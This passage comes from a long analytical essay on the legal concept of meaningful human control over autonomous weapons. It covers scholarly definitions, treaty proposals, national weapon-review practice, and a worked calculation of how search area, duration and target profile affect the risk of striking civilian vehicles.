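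She also saw some use in vagueness. International law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That rule settles the extreme cases but leaves room for disagreement about those in between. For instance, campaigners held that it already outlawed anti-personnel mines, while the United States argued that self-deactivating mines could be lawful.

Crootof used "floor" to mean the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, not a minimum amount of control. She argued that no definition of control should undercut these duties. A commander might have to choose between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. The bomber keeps a person closer to the target, but the guided weapon may kill fewer civilians and put fewer soldiers at risk. Crootof would reject outright any definition that favoured control even when it put soldiers and civilians in greater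 danger.

Crootof's examples mainly challenge ICRAC's requirements, because Article 36 asked only for accurate information rather than full awareness, and for a potential to intervene rather than a means of rapidly aborting every attack. A deeper disagreement remains over what counts as one attack. In its paper on the key elements, Article 36 (2016) pointed out that a large operation can look lawful overall while containing strikes that would be unlawful by themselves. The duties that make up Crootof's floor apply to attacks, so the floor's strength depends on how clearly an attack is defined. Her comparison of the bomber and the guided munition avoids this difficulty because both would carry out the same single strike.

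Another legal objection is that some elements repeat the law. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, a commentary from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argues that an element requiring information adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict already obliges combatants to gather it. That is largely true of information about the target. But a written element could spell out what a commander must understand about a weapon's sensors or target profile, which Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not do.

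Crootof disagreed with campaigners about accountability too. In April 2016 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, citing a 2015 paper by Article 36. They expected a duty of control to close the "accountability gap", in which a machine kills unlawfully and no one is liable. Crootof replied that it would not. A trained operator could make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and the weapon could still do something unexpected and terrible. International criminal law punishes wilful acts, and nobody in that case would have acted wilfully. She proposed a separate system of liability and compensation for such harm. If she is right, control cannot ensure accountability by itself, which is a reason to keep accountability as a separate element, as Article 36 did in 2016.

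### Roff's return to the question

Roff's second paper for CCW delegates, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?* (December 2016), starts from the premise that the law requires people to make decisions on distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to a summary in Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), she concluded that commanders can keep making those decisions only if states seriously limit the use of autonomous weapons. She considered learning systems unacceptable because commanders would find it very difficult to know their likely effects.

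The paper was also an attempt to reconcile Article 36's phrase with the American one. Roff explained her reasoning in *Magnifying human confusion*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay she wrote shortly after a 2024 conference in Vienna. The US Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons, which was also Moyes's starting point. American doctrine also distinguishes positive control, the assurance that forces carry out authorised instructions, from negative control, the prevention of unauthorised use. Roff thought both kinds of control fitted meaningful human control, and that Article 36's phrase and the American one meant essentially the same thing.

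Her account keeps Article 36's commitment to human legal judgement but centres on authority: who may authorise force, and how much of the task that person may delegate to a subordinate or a machine. In the 2024 essay she insisted that meaningful human control had always meant processes and rules, never physical control over a weapon. Like Crootof, she saw no sense in preferring a less accurate weapon merely because a person pulls its trigger.

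This reading fits the April 2016 paper, in which Roff and Moyes allowed timely intervention by "another system, process, or human". It fits less well with Moyes's own version, which requires human judgement at the moment someone activates the weapon. Rules and procedures are easy to document, so an assessor could confirm that an army has them. But an army can have excellent procedures and still lose control of a particular attack, which is why Article 36 had chosen the individual attack as its unit of analysis.

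### Conditions and roles instead of a list

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) replaced the list with two conditions on the whole system of people and machines. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", its actions must lead back to at least one person, among those who designed it or interact with it, who properly understood it technically and morally. If a commander wants to destroy tanks and spare buses, a weapon that strikes anything large and hot fails tracking, even if someone pressed a button to launch it. A weapon that reliably spares buses may pass tracking with nobody watching, but it fails tracing if no one involved understood how it tells the two apart. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven kept Article 36's concern with understanding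 and responsibility but dropped the requirement that someone act or intervene during the attack. Their conditions apply to driverless cars as well as weapons, but an assessor would struggle to observe whether a machine responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later turned tracking into design requirements by identifying whose reasons, and which kinds of reasons, a system's behaviour follows.

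In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, credited Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. They used the moral and legal reasons for wanting control to identify three roles that a person must play. Machines make mistakes that people would not, as when image-recognition systems took school buses for ostriches, so a person must serve as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from harming civilians. Criminal law requires intent or knowledge, so a person must be close enough to the decision to bear responsibility for it. Human dignity requires that moral agents, not machines, take decisions over life and death. They considered control meaningful only if people fill all three roles. Article 36 had elements for intervention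 and accountability in 2016, but none specifically for dignity.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also rejected any single formula for all weapons. They thought the Dutch "wider loop" was too permissive because it places no restraint on a weapon after launch. They thought a ban on all autonomy was too strict because it would rule out defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. They adapted a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and set out which uses they would allow at each step.

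| Division of work | Where it would be allowed |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, as the default |
| A program selects targets and a person must approve them | By agreed exception: planned strikes on targets that people chose beforehand; attacks on people or occupied objects in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
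| A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can veto | By agreed exception: purely defensive weapons that target objects |
| A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless tight limits on time and space make the choice of target traceable to the operator |

States would have to agree on each exception and specify the weapon's mission, surroundings and technical capabilities. Any weapon not covered by an exception would fall under the default. Of all the scholarly versions, this one comes closest to a checkable rule, because an assessor with access to a weapon's log could see whether a person approved a target, though not whether that person gave it any thought. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that people tend to trust machines too much, especially when their only task is to override decisions the machine has already made. The two scholars therefore want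 separate duties on design and training.

Amoroso and Tamburrini judged some existing weapons more strictly than Horowitz and Scharre did. Horowitz and Scharre accepted weapons that nobody can recall after launch, as long as trained operators understand how they behave. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches an area the operator has marked out and strikes targets it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini called this mode a borderline case but would not make it an exception, because the missile, not the user, appears to choose the target. They pointed out that the Royal Air Force had the missile modified for laser guidance because its original autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

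### Does the list look in the wrong place?

Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, compared the rival definitions in a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, and found that they had much in common. She objected to their narrow focus on the person operating the weapon, because armed forces spread control over an attack across a targeting process. She extended this argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) by examining military practice. She wrote that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which armed forces must apply them, and that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role.

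One of Horowitz and Scharre's cases illustrates her point. Before a strike on a fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have approved the target through a long process. The pilot who releases the bomb did not choose the target and depends on sensors and computers to find it. An assessor who asked only what the pilot knew might conclude that nobody had control, although several people had a good deal of it.

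The objection has some force against Article 36's 2013 list. Article 36 did ask for information to reach "others responsible for attack planning", but it required a human operator to take the positive action. The objection has more force against ICRAC's list, because ICRAC expected a single commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area.

In its papers of April 2016, two years before Ekelhof's post, Article 36 had already conceded most of what she argued. Roff and Moyes wrote that people find it easier to picture one person's judgement and action, but that in reality different people act at different points, for example by maintaining the weapon or gathering information about the area. They also divided control into three layers, before, during and after hostilities, and placed design and training in the earliest. Moyes's own paper described human control as part of a wider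 system, and his framework of accountability covered that system too.

Moyes and Ekelhof still differ on one point. Moyes accepted that many people and machines could supply information, but he held that an understanding of the aim, the technology and the context must at some point "coalesce" so that someone can make an informed judgement. Ekelhof's argument raises the possibility that this never happens. An analyst may propose a target, another officer may estimate the harm to civilians, a third may choose the weapon, and the operator may launch it days later, each knowing only a part.

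Moyes's requirement looks right for at least one legal duty. Proportionality requires comparing the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage, which nobody can do without both estimates. The law applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a group may share the task, but its members have to bring the estimates together. An assessor can therefore use Ekelhof's objection to decide where to look for the judgement, but the judgement is still needed.

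Machines can be spread out in the same way. In the networks of sensors, software and launchers that concerned Sari, some of the information behind a decision may be program output that no one on the targeting staff has examined.

### The campaign's treaty elements

Campaigners needed wording that states could put into a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) was the work of Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, and her students. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted Article 36 among its founding members. Docherty divided meaningful human control into three groups of components:

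- Decision-making components: the operator understands the surroundings and how the weapon works, including what it might identify as a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
- Technological components: the weapon is predictable and reliable, can pass relevant information to the operator, and allows a person to intervene after activation.
- Operational components: limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

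Docherty drew these components from international discussions and many publications, so they may owe something to several lists. The campaign cited Article 36 for the idea of target profiles, and quoted its 2016 paper on the advantages of the word "meaningful". The campaign's list keeps information, predictability, reliability and intervention from the four elements. It omits the outcome that the commander seeks, as do the ICRC's 2016 list and the states' 2025 text. Transparency is no longer a separate item, though part of it remains in the requirement that operators understand the weapon.

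The campaign also dropped accountability from the components and used it instead as a reason for requiring control, saying it would be legally difficult, and arguably unjust, to hold people liable for systems beyond their control. Horowitz and Scharre, who did not support the campaign's call for a ban, had already treated accountability as a purpose of control.

The campaign's operational components turned area and duration into limits that a treaty could impose directly. For Moyes, they had mattered because large areas and long durations make a commander's information less reliable. Docherty's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a companion set of questions and answers from February 2020, explained that such limits make it less likely that the information behind a decision will be out of date when the weapon strikes. They are also easier for an assessor to check, because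 anyone who has the mission plan can read off an area or a duration, whereas establishing what a commander understood takes much more evidence. But the campaign left the figures to negotiators, along with any minimum standard for predictability and reliability. It also did not describe any single component as sufficient or determine which ones a treaty should make compulsory.

The campaign replaced Article 36's "individual attacks" with "the use of force", arguing that the wider term covers policing and regulates conduct, so drafters need not foresee every new technology. In Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Docherty and the Harvard clinic added that it covers algorithms throughout the targeting process, in which many people and technologies share decisions. This answers Ekelhof's objection better than a rule about the operator would. But the wider term, like the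 ICRC's 2026 wording, does not specify a unit to which legal judgements apply. Other supporters of a treaty also adopted it. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the political scientist Frank Sauer cited Moyes's key elements but called for a binding duty to retain control over the use of force.

Docherty did not expect the treaty to ban defences such as Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun. These systems operate within tight parameters, target munitions, and allow a person to override them, so to her they seemed to remain under meaningful human control. The campaign therefore largely agreed with Horowitz and Scharre about existing defensive weapons.

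The campaign went beyond Article 36's four elements by proposing that a treaty could ban weapons that select people as targets, even if someone controls the weapon. These weapons use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent a human being, which the campaign considers a violation of human dignity. Under such a ban, a commander who understood the weapon, limited where it operated and could stop it at any moment would still break the treaty by using it against people.

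## Did Article 36 turn its list into a test?

Campaigners wrote the elements into a treaty proposal but left negotiators to set the figures. In November 2017, Article 36 had already rewritten its four headings as questions for the officials who decide whether a new weapon is lawful. Those questions are a test only if someone can answer them with evidence.

An element is checkable if it meets three conditions. It needs an indicator that an assessor can observe, such as a test result, a log entry or a working off switch. It needs a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. The assessor also needs access to the evidence. The limit on submunitions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions meets all three, because an inspector who has the weapon can count them. The phrase "adequately reliable" has an indicator, the failure rate in trials, but no threshold. A threshold does not have to be a number,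 since a rule that no person may fall within a target profile also separates a pass from a fail.

Two honest assessors can read the same file and disagree if there is no threshold. Even with a precise rule, outsiders who lack access have to take a government's word.

### The questions of November 2017

Delegations to the CCW had proposed two approaches, which they tended to treat as rivals. Some wanted a new legal duty of human control. Others relied on weapon reviews, the legal checks that article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of states when they develop or acquire a new weapon. (The organisation took its name from that treaty article.) In Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper for that month's meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, the organisation suggested combining them. States would accept the duty, and their weapon reviewers would use common guidance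 to judge whether a given system allowed enough control. The paper offered these questions as initial examples of such guidance:

| Element | Questions for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Technology | Are the parts that identify, select and apply force to targets sufficiently predictable, reliable and transparent? Is it clear how the system categorises targets? |
| Information | Which military objects fall within the target profile, and which other objects or people? How well have tests shown that the profile matches the intended targets in different settings? Can the area and period of operation be limited enough for a commander to assess the strikes that may follow? Are the weapon's physical effects acceptable if the time and place of a strike are uncertain? |
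| Action and intervention | How long can the system operate, and how many times can it apply force? Does it report back enough for a commander to judge whether it should continue? Can the commander deactivate it or change its settings after activation? |
| Accountability | Do the system and its operating procedures allow for command responsibility? What policies and structures make someone answerable for its technical performance? |

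The questions keep the April 2016 headings but cover less ground. None is about the outcome the commander seeks. Those under action and intervention all concern the period after activation. The judgement and action that start an attack come up only indirectly, in a question under information about whether a commander could make an informed assessment beforehand. Both gaps exist because a reviewer examines a weapon before anyone has planned an attack with it. At that stage there is no intended outcome or decision to assess, so the reviewer can find out only whether the weapon would permit control.

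Tests can provide good evidence on several of the questions. A test team can try to deactivate the weapon, read what it reports back, and present its sensors with buses and ambulances to see which ones match the target profile. Article 36 wanted reviewers to use technical specifications and performance data from realistic tests, and to look at the command structure in which a force would operate the weapon.

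Most of the questions have no threshold, because they use the word "sufficient". A commander must have sufficient information, the area must be sufficiently constrained, and the system must provide "sufficient capacity for intervention". Article 36 admitted that its framework draws no clear line between enough control and too little. It presented the questions as subsidiary tests that reviewers would have to weigh together. A reviewer could answer only a few of them with yes or no, such as whether a commander can deactivate the weapon, and that answer would not show whether the commander could do it in time.

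Article 36 set no fixed limits because the tests interact. In its example, a system with a broad target profile might need a tighter area and period of operation than one with a narrow profile. The number of things a weapon might wrongly strike grows with the area it searches, the time it spends searching and the range of objects that match its profile. A weapon that responds only to one type of air-defence radar could search a wide area for hours and detect little that resembles its target, while one that responds to any large, hot vehicle could soon encounter a bus.

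A single cap on area would therefore be too strict for the radar-seeker or too loose for the heat-seeker. But states could still set a maximum area and duration for each class of target profile, and an assessor could check a mission plan against those limits. Article 36 proposed no such limits. It argued that open-ended questions suit diverse future technologies and environments, and added that reviewers could still find some technology unacceptable whatever procedures surrounded it.

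### How weapon reviews work

When states negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025). Article 36 of the protocol instead requires each state to determine for itself whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances".

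The protocol prescribes no procedure. Colonel Damian Copeland, a lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, describes the usual four steps in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers first decide whether the item counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Next, they check whether a treaty specifically bans or restricts it. They then apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Finally, they apply any national policy that goes beyond the law. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use, and generally leave the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander who will later use it.

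This division of labour makes sense for a rifle, because a soldier chooses each target. But an autonomous weapon system does part of the targeting itself, so a reviewer who stops after the four steps does not consider most of what Article 36 wanted to ask about target profiles, area and time.

National practice also varies on the element of technology. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) collected answers from nine states for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. German reviewers receive a technical description that includes a statement on reliability. Dutch reviewers do not usually consider reliability, because the procurement process already deals with it. A Dutch review could therefore approve a weapon without answering part of Article 36's first question, even though other officials may have examined reliability thoroughly.

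Dutch reviewers attach conditions or restrictions to nearly all their opinions on weapons, and these bind the armed forces once the minister of defence has approved them. This suits Article 36's approach well. Article 36 asks whether area and time are "or can be" constrained, and a reviewer could answer by approving a weapon only for a stated area and duration.

A review can also go out of date. Article 36 gave the example of an armed drone under direct human control that a force reconfigures to take targeting instructions from a separate computer. It wanted reviewers to examine the whole system again after such a change, and after software changes. The legal scholar Russell Buchan sets a higher threshold in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). He argues that only a material change makes an existing weapon "new", and he rejects the view that states must review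 AI-enabled weapons continuously. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general, so it would not review a targeting program outside the weapon unless the program counted as an integral part of the system.

### Who conducts reviews and who sees them

Over 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but few of them are known to carry out reviews. Article 36 said in an April 2016 briefing paper that fewer than thirty states had a known review process. Buchan, citing a 2019 article, says fewer than twenty are known to conduct reviews. The two sources may have counted different things, and neither figure includes states that conduct reviews without disclosing them. The United States and Israel conduct reviews although neither has joined the protocol, and the United States does so as a matter of policy.

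States do not have to disclose their weapons reviews, and no international body checks that they conduct them. Belgium and the Netherlands give access only to officials who need to know. In Sweden, anyone may request records that are not classified, and New Zealand's law on official information may allow some access. Governments have reasons to keep reviews secret, since they can contain operational details and the manufacturer's proprietary data.

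Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether reviews stop problematic weapons. In 2016 Article 36 found no evidence that reviews had prevented the adoption of such weapons, but that is weak evidence that they fail. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Dutch reviewers warn the requesting service early if the answer will be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or submit something else. A successful objection might therefore never be recorded as a refusal.

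Article 36's questions do less to meet the access condition than the other two. The assessor would be an official of the state that wants the weapon. That official might see all the evidence, but a parliament, another government or a victim's lawyer would see almost none of it.

### Are reviews enough?

Some states have argued that reviews already cover autonomous weapon systems and that no new rule is needed. The United Kingdom told the CCW in 2015 that the review process was "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Israel has called reviews the best tool for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare.

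This position has strengths, since a review takes place before a weapon reaches the battlefield, covers any technology, and does not depend on an agreed definition of autonomy. A review can also lead to human control through existing law. Buchan argues that developers must satisfy reviewers that an AI-enabled system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to limit it to defence or to stable environments, require direct human control at all times, or reject it.

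Article 36 replied that reviewers can only compare a weapon with explicit legal obligations, and that no obligation states how much human control an attack requires. Without one, the organisation wrote, there would be "no specific basis from which to require such considerations" in a review. It concluded that an explicit duty of human control had to come first, and that the questions would then be a means of carrying it out.

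Article 36 had raised a deeper objection in its April 2016 paper on the key elements. It worried that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "an attack". Reviewers apply rules about attacks, so a weapon could pass its review because its own spread had loosened those rules. This objection would apply even to a state that reviewed every weapon conscientiously.

The reply is persuasive about which questions reviewers must ask, but less so about which others they may choose to ask. Norwegian reviewers already consider ethical concerns and non-binding standards, and Dutch reviews include general policy considerations. Either state could use Article 36's questions when it reviews its next weapon, without waiting for a treaty. The Netherlands could go further, because it interprets existing law as already requiring meaningful human control, which would oblige its reviewers to apply that standard.

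Article 36 had also changed its mind about how useful reviews could be. In its 2016 briefing, it urged states to keep weapon reviews separate from the talks on autonomous weapons because it feared that reviews would divert time and resources from an agreement. It also complained that review teams were small and made up mostly of lawyers. The SIPRI compendium gives a somewhat better picture, at least of the states that answered. Belgium's commission includes a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology, and Sweden's delegation has experts in arms technology.

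The 2016 briefing went further than the 2017 paper on outside access to reviews. Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had looked at how the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and less-lethal police weapons. They suggested that states consider publishing certain results, give independent bodies a role in enforcement, and reopen a review when new evidence of harm appears. The 2017 paper does not include these suggestions. An explicit duty would give every reviewer the same question, but two states could still answer it differently, and outsiders could not compare their reasons.

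### Did anyone adopt the questions?

No state, manual or later proposal appears to credit or repeat the 2017 questions. This is based on web searches for national review procedures, the planned update of the ICRC's guide, Australia's revised guide and a draft set of good practices. The searches did not trace citations of Article 36's paper. For the Australian guide and the good practices, they relied on summaries by people who work in the field, so a borrowed question could have been missed.

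The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which dates from 2006, would have been the obvious place for the questions. In 2016 the ICRC was updating it in consultation with states, and in 2019 The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* still described the update as forthcoming. The searches found no published update.

The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a much shorter list in its 2023 report. According to another post in the Lieber Institute's series, reviews should consider a weapon's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of targets, "as appropriate". The list covers part of the technology element and touches on target profiles, but it does not mention what a commander knows, whether anyone can intervene or who is accountable.

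Australia came closest with its revised guide, which Copeland described in March 2024. The guide adds a "functional review" for autonomous weapons and other new technology. Reviewers identify the legal rules that govern each targeting function, obtain performance data, and test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. In Copeland's outline, they also determine the appropriate level of human control, confirm the lines of human responsibility, and check for problems with reliability, predictability and explainability. They may find a function lawful in one setting and unlawful in another.

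All four of Article 36's elements have a counterpart in that outline, though it does not separately mention a commander's ability to intervene after activation. Copeland does not cite Article 36, and a military lawyer could have reached the same list from the law on targeting. The outline has no threshold either, since "appropriate" leaves the level of control to the reviewer. But the Australian method has one advantage over the 2017 questions, because it requires reviewers to identify the standard of legal compliance for each function before they analyse the data, and they could set a threshold at that step.

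Australia planned to test the functional review over the following one to two years. It also convened expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, where governments described their own procedures, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Goussac and Liivoja, who helped to write the good practices, want states to be open about how they review AI-enabled weapons even if they cannot reveal the results. They see national reviews as support for international rules and do not claim that reviews can replace them.

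Australia's example partly undercuts Article 36's claim that the duty must come first, because Australian reviewers began to ask about human control without one. Australia was not among the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. But Copeland presents human control as something that a state's own policy may bring into a review, so the state can also take it out. The Review Conference of November 2026 left open whether any new rules would bind states, so reviewers can still ask Article 36's questions, but no treaty requires them to.

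## Can it be checked what a commander knew?

Article 36 asked that the people who plan and decide on an attack have accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. This element concerns what particular people knew when they launched a particular attack, whereas weapon reviewers examine a weapon long before anyone uses it. To check it, an assessor needs evidence of what those people knew, such as an order, a test report or an image of the target area, and a standard for deciding whether they knew enough.

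### The outcome sought

Article 36 treated control over a weapon as a means of carrying out the commander's intent, so it began with the objective and included the consequences the commander wants to avoid. A full record would cover both, as in an order to destroy the armoured vehicles in a wood without hitting the farm next to it.

The intended target is the easiest information to check, as long as someone writes it down before the launch. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to direct each attack at a specific military objective, so an assessor can see whether a dated order names one and then compare the order with the result. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) reports that in Iraq in 2003 the US Army fired 108 rounds of SADARM, an artillery shell that finds armoured vehicles by itself, and destroyed 48 vehicles. That count gives some idea of how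 well the shells found vehicles, but only the orders could show whether they were the vehicles the Army wanted to hit.

A vague or outdated order is weaker evidence. "Enemy armour in the sector" names a kind of target but hardly a specific objective. Article 36 pointed out that a commander's intent may change while the weapon is still operating. None of the later lists would require a record of intent.

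### What the weapon treats as a target

To understand a weapon of this kind, a commander mainly has to understand its target profile. In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes defined a profile as the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. The profile of an anti-personnel mine may be a weight of more than 10 kilograms. The mine is designed for enemy soldiers, but civilians, animals and vehicles can be heavy enough to set it off too. Moyes wanted commanders to know about everything that falls within a profile, including things nobody intends to hit.

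Article 36 had illustrated the problem in November 2013 with sensor-fused artillery shells, naming the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish and French BONUS. A gun crew fires the shell at an area the commander has chosen. Above that area the shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and sweep their sensors over the ground in a narrowing spiral. Each submunition fires a slug of metal down into the first object that matches its target profile, or self-destructs if nothing matches. Once the shell is fired, the commander has no say in which object that is. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* gave the heat of a combat vehicle's engine as an example of a profile, and warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match it.

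The warning fits older shells better than newer ones. The BONUS Mk II also measures an object's shape with a laser and rejects anything too high, low or wide, while the SMArt 155 combines infrared sensors with radar. Jenzen-Jones judges that recent models distinguish military from civilian vehicles better than the older ones still in service, which have limited ability to do so. But a commander also needs to know which civilian vehicles still match the target profile, and how often. In May 2014 Article 36 complained that neither manufacturers nor the states fielding such weapons had published which civilian objects might match or what tests they had done to find out. They may have a military reason for not publishing this, since an enemy who knew the exact profile could disguise tanks to fall outside it.

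Moyes did not expect commanders to memorise sensor values. He thought testers should work out what the values mean in practice and tell commanders. This could go wrong, in his example, if testers try a heat-seeking weapon only on certain armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets only armoured vehicles. An assessor who read only the manual and the commander's training record would not find the error. The assessor has to go back to the tests and check which civilian vehicles the testers included and from what angles. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002), David Jacques of the US Air Force Institute of Technology proposed a way to get such data, which was to estimate match rates from flights on which an aircraft carries the sensor over vehicles without releasing it.

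Machine learning makes profiles harder to understand. Moyes warned that people may be unable to tell which features trigger recognition, and that the objects a system mistakes for targets may not look like targets to a human. Three months later, Moyes (2019) proposed banning such systems where commanders do not know the actual conditions that lead to force. Testers can count how often buses match a profile without knowing why, but the count covers only the objects they thought to include. If the profile is instead a weight above 10 kilograms, anyone can work out what else would match.

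Some participants in the CCW talks have suggested giving weapons an additional profile of things that should make them hold fire, such as ambulances. Moyes feared that commanders would then attack in places they knew little about. Such a profile would also undermine the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. He suggested a rule that commanders must not assume, in their legal judgements, that a weapon will recognise and avoid civilians. An assessor could check compliance using the written estimate of civilian harm, which should be the same whether or not the weapon has this feature.

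### How large an area, and for how long

A commander who knows the profile still has to know what is in the search area. For existing shells that area is small. The SMArt 155 searches about 35,000 square metres, starting from a height of 150 metres, according to slides by its manufacturer, Diehl BGT Defence (2008). The BONUS searches up to 32,000 square metres, according to BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*, and Jenzen-Jones says it does so in less than four seconds. Either area equals a circle roughly 200 metres across, and a commander with a drone overhead could probably see most of what is in it.

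Part of the shell's appeal, however, is that it can be fired with poor information about the target. The American company GD-OTS (2017) advertised the SMArt 155 as very effective "against targets with large target location errors", meaning targets whose position the firer knows only roughly. The sensor makes up for the commander's lack of information about the tank, but does much less to make up for a lack of information about the bus.

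A calculation with invented numbers shows how area, time and target profile combine. Suppose that there are d civilian vehicles per square kilometre in a search area of A square kilometres, and that r more arrive each hour during a search lasting T hours. The weapon then comes across dA + rT civilian vehicles on average. If each has a chance m of matching the target profile, the expected number of unintended matches is

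N = m(dA + rT)

If the vehicles turn up independently, the chance that none of them matches is e^(−N), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one unintended match is 1 − e^(−N).

| Invented case | d (per km²) | A (km²) | r (per hour) | T (hours) | m | N | Chance of at least one unintended match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell, countryside | 2 | 0.03 | – | negligible | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
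| Loitering munition, same countryside | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 95% |
| Loitering munition with a better sensor | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Loitering munition, almost empty desert | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Artillery shell, busy car park | 500 | 0.03 | – | negligible | 0.1 | 1.5 | 78% |

Engineers use the same kind of formula. Jacques multiplies the density of confusable objects by the chance that the weapon will attack one it encounters, and calls the result the false target attack rate. In his example of a munition searching 50 square kilometres for a single target, the chance of success drops quickly once this rate exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre. The invented heat-seeker has a rate of 0.2 in the countryside.

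In 2016 Article 36 wrote that greater area and time "necessarily mean reduced control" in environments of equal complexity. The first two cases in the table fit this claim, because N rises with A and T as long as d, r and m stay the same. In the other cases those values differ, and the effect can be large. A loitering munition over an almost empty desert is far less likely to match a civilian vehicle than a shell fired at a car park, although it searches an area more than 300 times as large. Article 36 allowed for differences in setting, noting that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land. In its 2017 questions for weapon reviewers, it also allowed for differences between sensors by calling for tighter limits on weapons with broad profiles. The claim holds with those qualifications, but an assessor cannot use it to rank two different weapons by area and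 time alone.

Still, a small area is a strong safeguard. To cut the loitering munition's chance of an unintended match in the countryside to the shell's 0.6 per cent through a better sensor alone, its makers would have to ensure that no more than one civilian vehicle in 5,000 matched. A small area also leaves more room for error by the commander. If traffic were four times as dense as the commander believed, the shell's chance would rise only to about 2.4 per cent.

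A civilian vehicle that matches is not always struck, because a weapon with one warhead may find a tank first. Moyes noted that such a weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian ones are nearby. If there were also three military matches in the area on average, the loitering munition's first match would be civilian about half the time. A weapon that could strike every match would hit three civilian vehicles on average. The formula also leaves out people near the target, and it overstates the chance of at least one match when vehicles of the same type travel together, because then either all of them match or none does.

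N measures risk, not control. A commander who knows that the car park is full is well informed and has a good reason not to fire. The formula is more useful to an assessor as a list of what a commander needs to know. For each input, the assessor could ask what figure the commander relied on, where it came from and how old it was. Some of these figures are harder to get than engineers assume. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, wrote that planners can take all the values from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle. But an order of battle lists military units, so commanders would need to observe the traffic to estimate how many school buses to expect.

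### How much knowledge is enough?

The formula does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. The harm that proportionality allows depends on the value of the target, so a 0.6 per cent chance of hitting a lorry might be acceptable in an attack on an air-defence battery, but the same chance of hitting a full school bus might not be in an attack on a single supply truck. Kish and colleagues calculated how to set a sensor to attack as many real targets as possible while keeping the chance of attacking a false one below a ceiling, but that ceiling "is set by the designer or mission planner". In their example, a munition without a ceiling had a 53.5 per cent chance of attacking the real target and a 31.8 per cent chance of attacking a false one. A 20 per cent ceiling on false attacks cut the chance of attacking the real target to 48.3 per cent.

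The match rate m is partly a choice, because a more permissive setting finds more tanks but also more buses. An assessor would therefore have to know which setting the crew used. Kish and colleagues found that the best schedule without a ceiling makes the sensor steadily less selective towards the end of the flight, when a wrong attack sacrifices less. In their example, varying the setting improved results by at most 3.4 per cent over a constant one. Moyes's proposal to prohibit target profiles that change during use would arguably rule out such variation, with little loss of military effectiveness.

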